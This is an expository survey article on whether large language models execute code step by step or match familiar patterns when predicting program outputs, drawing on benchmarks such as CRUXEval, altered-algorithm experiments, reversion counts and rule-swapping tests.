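# Whether language models simulate program execution or match patterns

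## What it means to predict a program's run

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Programmers mostly use these models to write code, but a model given a program and an input can often also state what the program would return, without running it, and write out the steps that seem to lead there. Researchers disagree about what happens when a model gets this right. The model may work through the program one instruction at a time, as a computer would, or its training data may have included so many similar programs that it can produce what such programs usually return. It could also do a bit of both, or use one procedure on easy programs and another on hard ones.

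A few terms make the disagreement easier to state, and one small Python function is enough to introduce them.

```
1  def f(numbers):
2      total = 0
3      for x in numbers:
4          if x > 1:
5              total += x
6      return total
```

The function starts a running total at 0, goes through a list, adds each number greater than 1, and returns the total. On the list [3, 1, 2] it returns 5. Here is the whole run:

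| Step | Line | What happens | x | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the total starts at 0 | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | the loop takes the first number | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 > 1 is true | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 goes into the total | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | the loop takes the next number | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 > 1 is false | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | the loop takes the next number | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 > 1 is true | 2 | 3 |
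| 9 | 5 | 2 goes into the total | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | no numbers remain | 2 | 5 |
| 11 | 6 | the function returns 5 | 2 | 5 |

A *program state* is the values of all variables and the position in the code at one moment of a run. Each row of the table gives one state, leaving out the variable `numbers`, which stays [3, 1, 2] throughout. Steps 2 and 3 have the same values but are different states, because they are at different positions in the code and the program does different things next. The *trace* is the sequence of executed lines and program states in one run, so the whole table is a trace.

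A *path* is coarser, since it records the sequence of branches a run takes but not the values. Here the run enters the loop, the test is true on the first pass, false on the second and true on the third, and the loop ends. The list [5, 0, 9] produces the same path and returns 14, while [3, 2] produces a shorter path and returns 5. Paths matter in software testing, where symbolic execution (running a program on unknowns instead of values) and fuzzing (running it on many generated inputs) are two ways of exploring them.

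*Output prediction* means stating what a program returns on a given input without running it, such as what `f([3, 1, 2])` returns in the toy program. *Input prediction* means finding an input that makes the program return a given output. If the target is 5, then [5], [3, 2], [3, 1, 2] and many other lists work. If the target is 1, no list works, since the function only adds numbers above 1, but following a single run isn't enough to show this.

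### How a language model produces an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network takes in all the text so far and runs it through its layers once. This is a *forward pass*. The new token then joins the text, and the next forward pass starts from the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recurrence:

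Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's prompt, M is the network, and ⊕ means appending the new token. The model repeats this step until the answer is complete.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each token, however hard the problem is. Suppose the prompt ends with `f([3, 1, 2]) ==` and the model has to answer immediately. It must then finish computing the answer within the forward pass that outputs "5". That may well be possible for a list of three numbers, but a model that followed the loop one step at a time would run out of layers on a list of three hundred.

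The model can get around this by writing before it answers. The text it writes first is its *chain of thought*, and a *reasoning model* is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the toy program, the text might run "x is 3, total is 3; x is 1, skip; x is 2, total is 5". Each step is small. To write the last one, a forward pass needs only the latest total and the next number, which are both in the text.

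In this sense, written text can serve as memory. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory goes blank, and in between they can read the board and add one word. They could still solve a long problem if they wrote down what they would need next. Real systems also store some internal results from earlier passes in a key-value cache, but only to save time, because the network could rebuild the cache from the text. The person may, however, do several sums in their head and write down only the result, or use an abbreviation that means something else to a visitor. The board therefore holds what the person needs to continue, which may be much less than a full record of the work.

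Models predict a program's run much more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested several models on 1,600 questions about runs of 371 programs, with no tools and no way to execute code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% correctly at a high reasoning setting and 25.2% at the minimum. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 63.8% and 8.6% correctly. The gaps are all large, but their exact sizes are hard to compare across models because each provider defines its own settings.

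### From *Learning to Execute* to scratchpads

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and updates an internal memory, to predict what short programs print. The programs used arithmetic, assignments, if-statements and single loops, and each printed one integer. The network's answers were often close but wrong. For example, one program started at 1079 and added 4729 ten times, which gives 48369. The network from their best training schedule predicted 48009, even though the researchers gave it the correct earlier digits when it predicted each new one.

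An answer like that looks more like an estimate than a calculation. In a section of their paper called "Critique", Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that a network could score well on addition by adding each column of digits and ignoring the carries, or by memorizing all the sums of two-digit numbers. They wrote that they did not know "how heavily our model relies on memorization". They suggested finding out by trying the network on programs very different from those in its training data, but left that test for later.

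By 2021 language models could write working code, but they were bad at predicting what code would do, even when it solved problems they could solve themselves. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to models having to answer in a single forward pass. They trained models to write a trace in a "scratchpad" before answering, recording each line as it ran and then the variables. On short synthetic programs, a model with about 137 billion parameters predicted 20% of outputs correctly after training on direct answers, and 41.5% after training on traces. In one respect, this made it harder to tell whether models simulate execution or match patterns, because a model that writes out a trace looks as if it is executing the program.

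### CRUXEval

Much of the later work uses or extends *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a test made up of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input and its output. Code Llama 34B wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues gave the model the name of a standard Python operation on strings, lists or dictionaries and asked for a function that used that operation, along with five inputs. This produced about 102,000 candidate functions, which they ran to get the true outputs.

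Gu and colleagues then filtered the functions to keep problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without writing anything down. They removed functions with floating-point numbers, arithmetic on two large integers, imports, randomness or more than 300 characters of code, and drew the final 800 at random from the rest. A model's failure on CRUXEval is therefore hard to attribute to difficult arithmetic.

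The test has two tasks, output prediction and input prediction. In both, a computer grades the answer by running the function, so any input that gives the right output passes the input task. One function strips every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end. The input "xxxxaaee" ends in "e", so the first operation does nothing, the second removes the two e's, and the result is "xxxxaa". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered "xxxx", which would be right if the operations came in the opposite order. When asked for an input that gives "xxxxaa", it offered "xxxxaae", which works.

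GPT-4 had the best scores in 2024. It got 67% on input prediction and 63% on output prediction when it answered directly, and 75% and 81% with a chain of thought. Gu and colleagues find the much larger gain on outputs intuitive, because predicting an output only takes following the program step by step, whereas finding an input takes a harder kind of reasoning.

Newer models have surpassed these scores. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) reported in *CWM* that Code World Model, a fairly small model with execution traces in its training data, scored 94.3% on output prediction. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 684 of the functions. Scores are now too high to distinguish strong models on the original test.

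### Why a correct output does not show how the model reached it

A correct output does not show that a model executed the program, because some wrong procedures give the same output. On [3, 1, 2], a model could get the right answer, 5, by adding the first and last numbers or by misreading the test as "skip the ones". A model can also sometimes guess correctly, since a few CRUXEval functions have only two possible results. Gu and colleagues describe two such functions on which GPT-4 was consistently wrong, even with a chain of thought, while other models sometimes got them right.

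More inputs help with this. On [4, 1, 3, -2] the toy program returns 7, while adding the first and last numbers gives 2 and skipping the ones gives 5. Spiess and colleagues did the same thing on a large scale, with ten new inputs for each CRUXEval function. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%, and it got every input right for only 56% of the functions. The functions had not changed, so its 99% on the published inputs cannot have come from a reliable grasp of what they do. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and memorized answers are one obvious suspect, though the drop alone does not prove it. (Spiess and colleagues also ran both models at their default settings, which may differ in how much reasoning they allow.)

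But new inputs can only expose procedures that are wrong. They cannot separate two procedures that are both right. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, use an example in which a loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the program then doubles the sum. A computer goes round the loop a thousand times and returns 999,000. Anyone who remembers the formula for such sums can multiply 1000 by 999 and be done. Both methods give the same output for every loop length, so no number of correct outputs could reveal which one a model had used. (Whether the formula counts as simulating the program or as recognizing a familiar pattern is partly a matter of definition. It does take knowing what the code means.)

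Asking about the middle of a run gives slightly better evidence of whether a model simulates it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tests models on the final output of a long run and on the values of certain variables during and just after a loop in that run. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its high setting, got 77.0% of the final outputs but only 65.5% and 63.5% of the intermediate states. Some of that gap may come from the format, since a state question can require several values at once. Still, a model that had tracked every state on the way to the output should not do much worse on the states.

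Researchers can also check the reasoning a model writes out. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts check the reasoning behind correct output predictions on 479 programs from coding contests. For the open models, the share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning ranged from 3% for Qwen3-Coder to 55% for Llama 3.2. It was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, although both came out after the contest problems were public and may have trained on them. Qin and colleagues use a training scheme that gives a model no reward for a correct answer unless every step of its written trace is also correct.

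The strongest models in that comparison nearly always wrote sound steps. Such steps are better evidence of simulation than an output alone, but they are still evidence about what the model writes. If Levy and colleagues are right that the text need not record the computation behind it, a model could write a flawless trace and get its answer some other way.

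## Three accounts of how models do it

Researchers explain correct predictions in three main ways: as execution, as pattern matching, or as a mixture of procedures.

### Execution

On the execution account, a model works roughly like a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code. The model keeps track of the current program state, applies the language's rule for the next line to get a new state, and repeats this until the program ends.

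The best argument for this account is that models succeed on new programs. No training set can include more than a small fraction of the possible programs, so a model that keeps correctly predicting the outputs of new ones must be working them out from the code somehow. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) generated list-processing programs at random, and the reasoning models of early 2025 correctly predicted nearly all of the outputs.

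In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) looked inside a network to test the claim that a model trained only to predict text does not learn what programs mean. They defined a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces. Their small model learned to write programs that steer a robot around a grid, from text that showed the grid before and after each program but never in between. A small classifier could still often predict the robot's position partway through a program from the network's internal activations. Jin and Rinard concluded that predicting text can be enough to learn a language's semantics. The result bears only indirectly on output prediction, because their model was writing programs.

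In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière came closer to that task. They trained a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to follow assignments such as k = 2, j = k, w = j and state the value of w. It got more than 99.9% of new programs right, and experiments on its activations suggest that it passes the value along the chain. The programs had no arithmetic, branches or loops.

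### Pattern matching

On the pattern-matching account, a model recognizes what kind of program the prompt contains and outputs the result such programs usually produce. If asked for the steps, the model writes a trace that looks right for that kind of program.

In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) credit the most powerful models with "relatively strong execution capabilities". But they found that the process was fragile and seemed to "rely heavily on pattern recognition". In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to simulate sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. All correct sorting algorithms return the same output for a given list, so a model that recognizes one can sort the list without simulating the algorithm.

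GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have done this. It did better on well-known algorithms such as insertion sort than on rare ones, and its accuracy had little to do with how much work the algorithm required. It wrote much less text for the longest lists than for shorter ones but was still accurate. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". When they changed other famous algorithms slightly, so that the usual result was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply.

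Models may also rely on what individual symbols usually mean. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the formal rules of a small C-like language in the prompt and then changed them, for example so that + meant subtraction. Most models did much worse under the changed rules, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as before on the simplest programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports that open-source models still rely more on what they learned in training than on the rules in the prompt, even on the simpler task of predicting a program's exit code.

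*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) suggests why training might produce this. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces any reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and the result is often "right answer, wrong logic". The paper therefore proposes rewarding a model for each intermediate value it predicts correctly.

The findings have changed as models have improved. Yang and colleagues tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They judged the behavior of the earlier ones "consistent with pattern matching" and found that the newest reasoning models generalized well, so their paper supports each account for different models. (Martin Rinard is an author of both this paper and the robot study.) La Malfa and colleagues' sorting results come from the older kind of model. For reasoning models, the best remaining evidence of pattern matching comes from tests like Thimmaiah and colleagues',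 which give familiar symbols new meanings.

### A mixture of procedures

According to the mixture account, models use several procedures, depending on the program and on how much they can write before answering. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* lists three possible procedures: simulating the updates, deriving a formula, and recognizing the algorithm.

There is also a structural reason to expect a mixture. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe keeping track of a changing state as computing

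sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where s is the state, x is the next input and f is the rule for updating. In a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers, so each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the one before it. This is why a model that does the updates one by one runs out of layers unless it writes the state down.

For some update rules the model can do without the writing, by replacing the whole series of updates with a single function g:

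f(… f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂) …, xₜ) = g(s₀, x₁, …, xₜ)

If this is right, a model could do short or regular computations inside the network, but would have to do long, irregular ones in the text it writes.

Experiments on small tasks support the idea that networks learn more than one procedure. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to find the order of a set of objects after a sequence of swaps. The models learned one of two mechanisms. One resembles an *associative scan*, which combines neighboring swaps into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so that a thousand swaps take about ten rounds. The other first checks whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, then uses a scan to choose among the rest. Li and colleagues could steer a model toward either mechanism by first training it on a suitable intermediate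 task.

A single network can also combine procedures. Wu and colleagues' network first learned the crude rule of answering with the number on the first line of the program. It later learned to follow the chain of assignments, but kept the crude rule and overrode it only when necessary.

The mixture account's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which procedure a model will use on which programs.

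### An interpreter also matches patterns

The contrast between execution and pattern matching is less clear than it looks, because interpreters match patterns too. Take step 9 of the toy run, where the total is 3, x is 2, and the line says to add x to the total. In the formal rules of a programming language, even this takes several small steps:

| Expression | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
| total = total + x | replace a variable with its value |
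| total = 3 + x | replace a variable with its value |
| total = 3 + 2 | replace two numbers joined by + with their sum |
| total = 5 | store the number under the variable's name |

Thimmaiah and colleagues describe execution as repeatedly selecting and combining rules. Each rule applies wherever the code has a certain shape, whatever the rest of the program does.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows how much this kind of matching can compute. The paper uses a *Lag system*, a simple model of computation from the 1960s with a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each matching only two symbols, and proved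 that it can carry out any computation a computer can. They then wrote a single prompt that got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly. Since the rules are all the system needs, they concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

They also proved that a language model far simpler than Gemini would do, namely a table that picks each symbol by looking at no more than the three before it. Such a table does nothing but match patterns, and it can still run any program. (The setup does need a special way of generating text, in which new symbols join the end of a long string while the model reads from the front. It also doesn't show what Gemini does when someone simply hands it a Python function.)

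The question is therefore whether a model matches whole programs or single steps. Researchers who write about pattern matching mean patterns of different sizes. In La Malfa and colleagues' sorting experiment, the pattern is a whole algorithm, while in *Faith and Fate* (2023), an influential study of multi-step problems, it is part of a computation. *Faith and Fate* found that models tended to be right when the partial computations a problem required were frequent in their training data, and called this "linearized subgraph matching".

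Thimmaiah and colleagues' result is harder to interpret than their title suggests, because the pattern in their experiment can be as small as the meaning of a plus sign. A model that adds where the new rules say to subtract may still be going through the program one step at a time, but with the ordinary rule for +. Writing out a chain of thought raised the accuracy of non-reasoning models by nearly 50 percentage points under the standard rules, but by almost nothing when the symbols swapped meanings. Models that stepped carefully through the program with the wrong rules would produce the same result. They would still be failing to follow the prompt, but in a different way from models that recall a program's usual output.

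The grain matters because it limits which new inputs a model can handle. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In the toy program, lists that begin [3, 1] or [3, 0] both bring the total to 3, so the program returns the same result for both if they continue the same way. A learner that had seen the two beginnings give equal outputs a few times could treat them as interchangeable. If it had also seen that [3, 1, 9] returns 12, it could answer 12 for [3, 0, 9] without knowing anything about addition. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalizing by such substitutions, and they call the set of inputs a learner can reach this way the *coverage* of its training data.

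They then trained small networks on made-up functions for which no other method would help. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long they trained. Writing out intermediate results made the patterns smaller, so the networks needed less data. In a three-step task, doubling the number of symbols multiplied the training examples needed by about six when the network answered directly, and by a little over three when it wrote out the steps.

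An interpreter has no such boundary, because its rule for + also covers numbers it has never processed. Real code also gives a learner more to generalize from than random functions do. Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalize: using a property of an operation, such as giving the same result when its inputs are swapped, and reusing one operation in different positions. An interpreter does the second each time it goes around a loop.

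### Why a sound shortcut is neither recall nor execution

Some correct procedures neither follow the program's states nor recall the answer. Suppose someone works out the toy program's output by picking out the numbers above 1 and adding them from smallest to largest. On [3, 1, 2] they get 2 and then 5. The answer is right, but they haven't followed the program's states, because its total is never 2. They haven't recalled the answer either, since the method works on any list, including new ones.

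The method works because numbers can be added in any order. The earlier formula for summing a loop is a shortcut of the same kind and saves much more work. The associative scan is another, and it works because swaps can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order.

We can distinguish a sound shortcut from a mere habit by removing the reason the shortcut works. If line 5 of the toy program becomes `total = x - total`, order starts to matter. On [3, 1, 2] the program now returns -1, but going from smallest to largest gives 1. A model that used the shortcut because it had inferred that order was irrelevant should now drop it, while one that simply associates loops like this with sums will still answer 5.

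### Four marks of simulation

Simulation needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether patterns are involved. Researchers can define it by four features taken together, and they can test for each one.

A simulating model has a state that corresponds to the program's. It must reach the program's states in order, but it can take many steps of its own between them. Schuurmans and colleagues' proof gives an exact example. For each step of the simulated machine, the Lag system later reaches a turn at which its string encodes the machine's memory, position and internal state, and these turns come in the same order as the machine's steps. With a string of ten symbols, one move to the left takes 20 turns and one move to the right takes at least 840.

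Its answers also depend on the rules. If someone changes a line of the program or the meaning of an operator, the later states and the output should change accordingly, even if the model has never seen that combination.

If a model writes down every state, its work grows with the number of steps, so a run twice as long needs about twice as much text. For the same doubling, the associative scan needs only one more round, and a formula may need no extra work. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this growth when it wrote less about longer lists.

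Finally, the model uses the state to get its answer. In the toy run, the total is 3 after the first number. If an experimenter changes that to 10 in the model's written steps, the run should end at 12. A model that still answers 5 has either corrected the error or obtained its answer some other way. The corresponding test inside the network is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

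No single mark is enough to show that a model simulates execution. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, networks that could only match patterns still grouped inputs by their intermediate result, and such a grouping looks like a program state. A written trace can contain the right states and get longer as the program runs longer, yet have no effect on the answer. A sound shortcut can respond to every change in the rules without going through the program's states. A model that applies the usual meaning of + even when the rules redefine it may have every mark except sensitivity to the rules.

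### What each account predicts

In the table below, pattern matching means matching whole programs or large pieces of them, because matching single steps would predict the same results as execution. *Reversion* means giving the answer for the familiar version of a program when the model was given an altered one.

| Test | Execution | Pattern matching | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered programs | About as accurate as on equally hard familiar programs | Frequent reversion, especially when the original is well known | Accurate where the model steps through the code or checks its shortcut, with reversion elsewhere |
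| Longer runs | More text for more steps, and more chances for a mistake; direct answers fail once the layers run out | Familiarity matters more than length, and the text need not grow | Regular loops stay cheap, while long irregular runs need written steps |
| Edited steps | The answer follows from the edited state, unless the model notices the edit | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the edit only if the model was relying on the text |
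| Internal state | Activations encode the program's states, and patching them changes the answer as the program would | Activations encode the kind of program and its likely result, and any intermediate states have little effect on the answer | Program states over short stretches, or quantities that belong to a shortcut, such as whether a count is odd or even |

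## Programs and language rules the model has not seen

A model that works out a program's output from the code should do about as well on an unfamiliar program as on an equally hard familiar one. Researchers test this by changing what a well-known program does, rewriting a program so that it looks different but does the same thing, or changing the rules of the programming language.

### Famous algorithms with small changes

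La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024). They paired each of five well-known algorithms with a variant that had the same length and took about as much work but returned a different result.

| Familiar algorithm | Variant |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Padovan numbers |
| Bubble sort, smallest first | Bubble sort, largest first |
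| Sum of the first n whole numbers | The even ones added and the odd ones subtracted |
| Is n prime? | Is n + 1 prime? |
| Sum of the first n numbers in a Collatz sequence | Sum of only the even ones |

The two programs in the first pair have nearly identical code, but their results soon diverge. One computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two numbers before it, and the other computes Padovan numbers, each the sum of the numbers two and three places back. The tenth Fibonacci number is 55, while the tenth Padovan number (starting from three ones) is 9.

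La Malfa and colleagues gave the functions neutral names and used the version of each algorithm that appears most often on GitHub, a large site for sharing code. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on all the familiar algorithms, and much less accurate on the variants. This was not because they couldn't follow code at all. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were fairly reliable on randomly generated programs made up of assignments, additions and subtractions, which they cannot have memorized. (Those programs had no loops, so they were also simpler than the algorithms.)

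The researchers also prompted the models to simulate the program one instruction at a time and report the trace after each iteration. This improved accuracy on the variants only slightly, which suggests that the lack of a request was not the only reason the models had skipped the simulation.

Another of their experiments suggests where the errors come from. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a model that continues whatever text it receives, the beginning of the Padovan function. The model's third most likely next token would have turned it into the Fibonacci function. In a later paper, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same model had memorized at least part of a public test about tracking objects. When given the start of some test items, it reproduced the rest almost word for word, including the answers.

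But a drop in accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistake a model made. A model that answers 55 for the tenth Padovan number has probably mistaken the program for Fibonacci, while one that answers 10 may have followed the right program and made an arithmetic error.

### Counting the answers that belong to the original program

Yang and colleagues separated these two kinds of mistake by counting reversions, in which a model gives the original program's answer after the program has changed. For example, changing `>` to `>=` on line 4 of the toy program makes it return 6 instead of 5 on [3, 1, 2]. A model that still answers 5 has made a reversion.

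To alter a program, they tried every change in a single place. A change could replace an arithmetic, comparison or logical operator, replace `continue` with `break`, or alter a number. They threw out any version that crashed or returned the same output as before, so reversion is always an error. They then kept the remaining version that ran most nearly the same lines as the original. Without this last step, some altered programs would have been trivial. For instance, if `>` became `<` in the toy program, the run on [3, 1, 2] would never reach line 5 and the answer would be 0.

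They did this for three sets of programs, which differ in how familiar they should be:

- *Common functions.* GPT-4o proposed 100 ordinary operations on lists, and the researchers added ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms. GPT-4o then wrote the code for all 112, with clear names such as `binary_search`.
- *Random programs.* The researchers sampled 100 programs from a small list-processing language and translated them into Python. One of them removes the first two items from one list, then returns either what is left or the last item of another list, depending on whether that other list starts with a number above 1. It is hard to imagine anyone writing this on purpose.
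- *Contest solutions.* These are programs that people submitted to LeetCode, a site that runs programming contests. One group of 184 problems dates from May to August 2023, before the training data of any tested model ended. Another 190 date from August 2024 or later, by which time the training data of all the models had ended.

The table gives percentage results for six of the ten models on the first two sets. The first three listed are conventional models, which the researchers prompted to write a chain of thought, and the last three are reasoning models.

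| Model | Common functions, original | Common functions, altered | Reversion on altered | Random programs, original | Random programs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
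| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder 33B, from November 2023, gave the original program's answer for more than half of the altered common functions. On functions of around 15 lines it did so 77% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B came out a year later and did much better, but nearly all of its remaining mistakes on altered functions seem to be reversions. (The comparison is approximate, because the reversion figures leave out programs that return true or false. On those, any wrong answer would count as reversion.)

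The random programs work as a control. Reversion on them stayed below 8% for every model, and altering them made almost no difference to accuracy. If models gave the original program's answer by accident, because a small change to a program produces a similar output, reversion should be common on random programs too. The high reversion on common functions must therefore have something to do with their being common.

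DeepSeek-Coder scored 91.7% on the original common functions but only 45.8% on the random ones. A benchmark of only common functions would therefore have overstated its ability to predict programs in general.

DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 46.8% of the older original contest solutions right and 34.5% of the newer ones, which suggests that it had memorized some of the older material. GPT-4o did nearly as well on the newer originals (89.4%) as on the older ones (91.2%), but altering the newer programs still lowered its score by about 10 points. A new program can still be full of familiar patterns, which is a problem for benchmarks that rely only on publication dates to avoid memorized material.

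Reasoning models lost at most about 4 points when Yang and colleagues altered a program from any of the three sets. Size cannot explain this, since QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B have the same number of parameters. The reasoning models had different training, but they also had no limit on how much they could write before answering, while the researchers capped DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder at 4,096 tokens. The experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of output length, but it does show that writing out some reasoning isn't enough, because the conventional models did that too.

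### Which version a model would rather predict

A model might be equally accurate on original and altered programs because it generalizes, or because the altered programs were just as familiar to it as the originals. Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment to distinguish these explanations. They showed each model both versions of a program and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about and predict its output. The researchers did not tell the model that one program was an alteration of the other, and they presented each pair in both orders.

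With random programs, the models chose the original about half the time (47% to 56%), which makes sense if neither version looks more familiar. With common functions, they chose it 79% to 99% of the time. The reasoning models had some of the strongest preferences for the original. DeepSeek-R1 chose it in 95.0% of cases, o3-mini in 97.4% and QwQ-32B in 98.9%.

The alterations made the common functions less familiar even to the reasoning models, yet those models predicted the altered versions almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the newer models generalize. They conclude that the older models do not, because those models were accurate on familiar programs, were inaccurate on altered ones, and made errors that matched the original program.

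The models may prefer the original programs because they are more confident about code that makes sense, rather than because they have seen those particular programs. Changing one operator in a working function usually produces something that looks like a bug. The results on contest solutions support this explanation. On problems from after their training data ended, the three reasoning models still chose the original 85% to 89% of the time, although they are very unlikely to have seen those solutions. This makes little difference to the question of generalization, because either way the models recognized one version as more normal and could still predict the other.

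For small programs, these near-perfect scores rule out the explanation that reasoning models mostly recall the output of a similar program. The random programs had at most 24 lines, and their inputs were lists of three to five small numbers. The scores don't show that the models follow the states in order, because a model could also get every altered program right by using sound shortcuts.

### Changes that keep the meaning

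The alterations so far all change what a program returns. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska instead make changes that leave a program's behavior alone, such as renaming variables and unrolling loops. To unroll a loop is to write out its body once for each pass. Here is the toy program for lists of three numbers, with new names and no loop:

```
def g(a):
    b = 0
    if a[0] > 1:
        b += a[0]
    if a[1] > 1:
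        b += a[1]
    if a[2] > 1:
        b += a[2]
    return b
```

On [3, 1, 2] this returns 5, as before. A model that follows the code should handle both versions equally well. If a model's answer changes between them, it must have depended on how the code looked, which would be good evidence against simulation.

We learn less from an alteration that leaves the correct output unchanged. A model might recognize both versions as "add up the larger numbers" and get 5 without following either of them. The more firmly a model associates a type of program with a type of result, the better it should do on this test, because the usual result is still correct. Such a model would fail if the alteration changed the output. A model therefore needs to pass both kinds of test before its answers count as evidence that it works from the code.

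Renaming variables alone does not seem to hinder strong models much. For the simplest set of programs in their benchmark, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names such as `maxIter` with random strings. GPT-5-mini still predicted the final values correctly for all of these programs, and o3-mini for 94%. They did not test the same programs with the original names, so any loss of accuracy from renaming is unknown, but it can hardly be large for GPT-5-mini. Yang and colleagues' random programs also use uninformative names such as `a1` and `v2`. Other researchers go further by comparing equivalent implementations of one function or adding misleading names and comments.

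### Changing the rules of the language

A new Python program still follows the rules of Python, which a model has learned from an enormous number of other programs. Changing the rules makes them unfamiliar too. Python itself allows some changes of this kind. For example, a programmer can define a new type of number for which `+` subtracts, so that 10 + 3 gives 7. A person reading such code has to ignore the usual meaning of `+`.

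In the benchmark PLSemanticsBench, Thimmaiah and colleagues put the rules of a small C-like language in the prompt. They wrote the rules in two formats. In the *small-step* format, each rule covers one tiny operation, so addition needs separate rules for working out the left side, working out the right side and adding the results. In the *K* format, a single rule covers addition. The main task is to predict the final value of every variable.

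Two modified versions of the language change its rules. In the *swapped* version, familiar operators trade meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". In the *new-symbol* version, signs from the extinct Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords such as `while` and `break`. Both versions force a model to look up what the symbols mean, but only the swapped symbols already have a meaning the model knows.

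To check that models could read the notation, the researchers had them match individual rules with English descriptions before the main test. Most models got nearly all of them right, including the changed rules, so confusion about the notation is unlikely to explain failures on the main test.

These are some of the results on human-written programs, with the rules in the K format. Each figure is the percentage of programs for which the model got all the final values right.

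| Model | No rules in the prompt | Ordinary rules | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, with chain of thought | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped operators than with new symbols. The operators' old meanings seem to interfere with applying the new ones. If the main difficulty were applying unfamiliar rules, the new symbols should have been at least as hard, because they replace the keywords as well. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 72% of programs right with symbols it had hardly ever seen, but only 21% when familiar symbols had new meanings.

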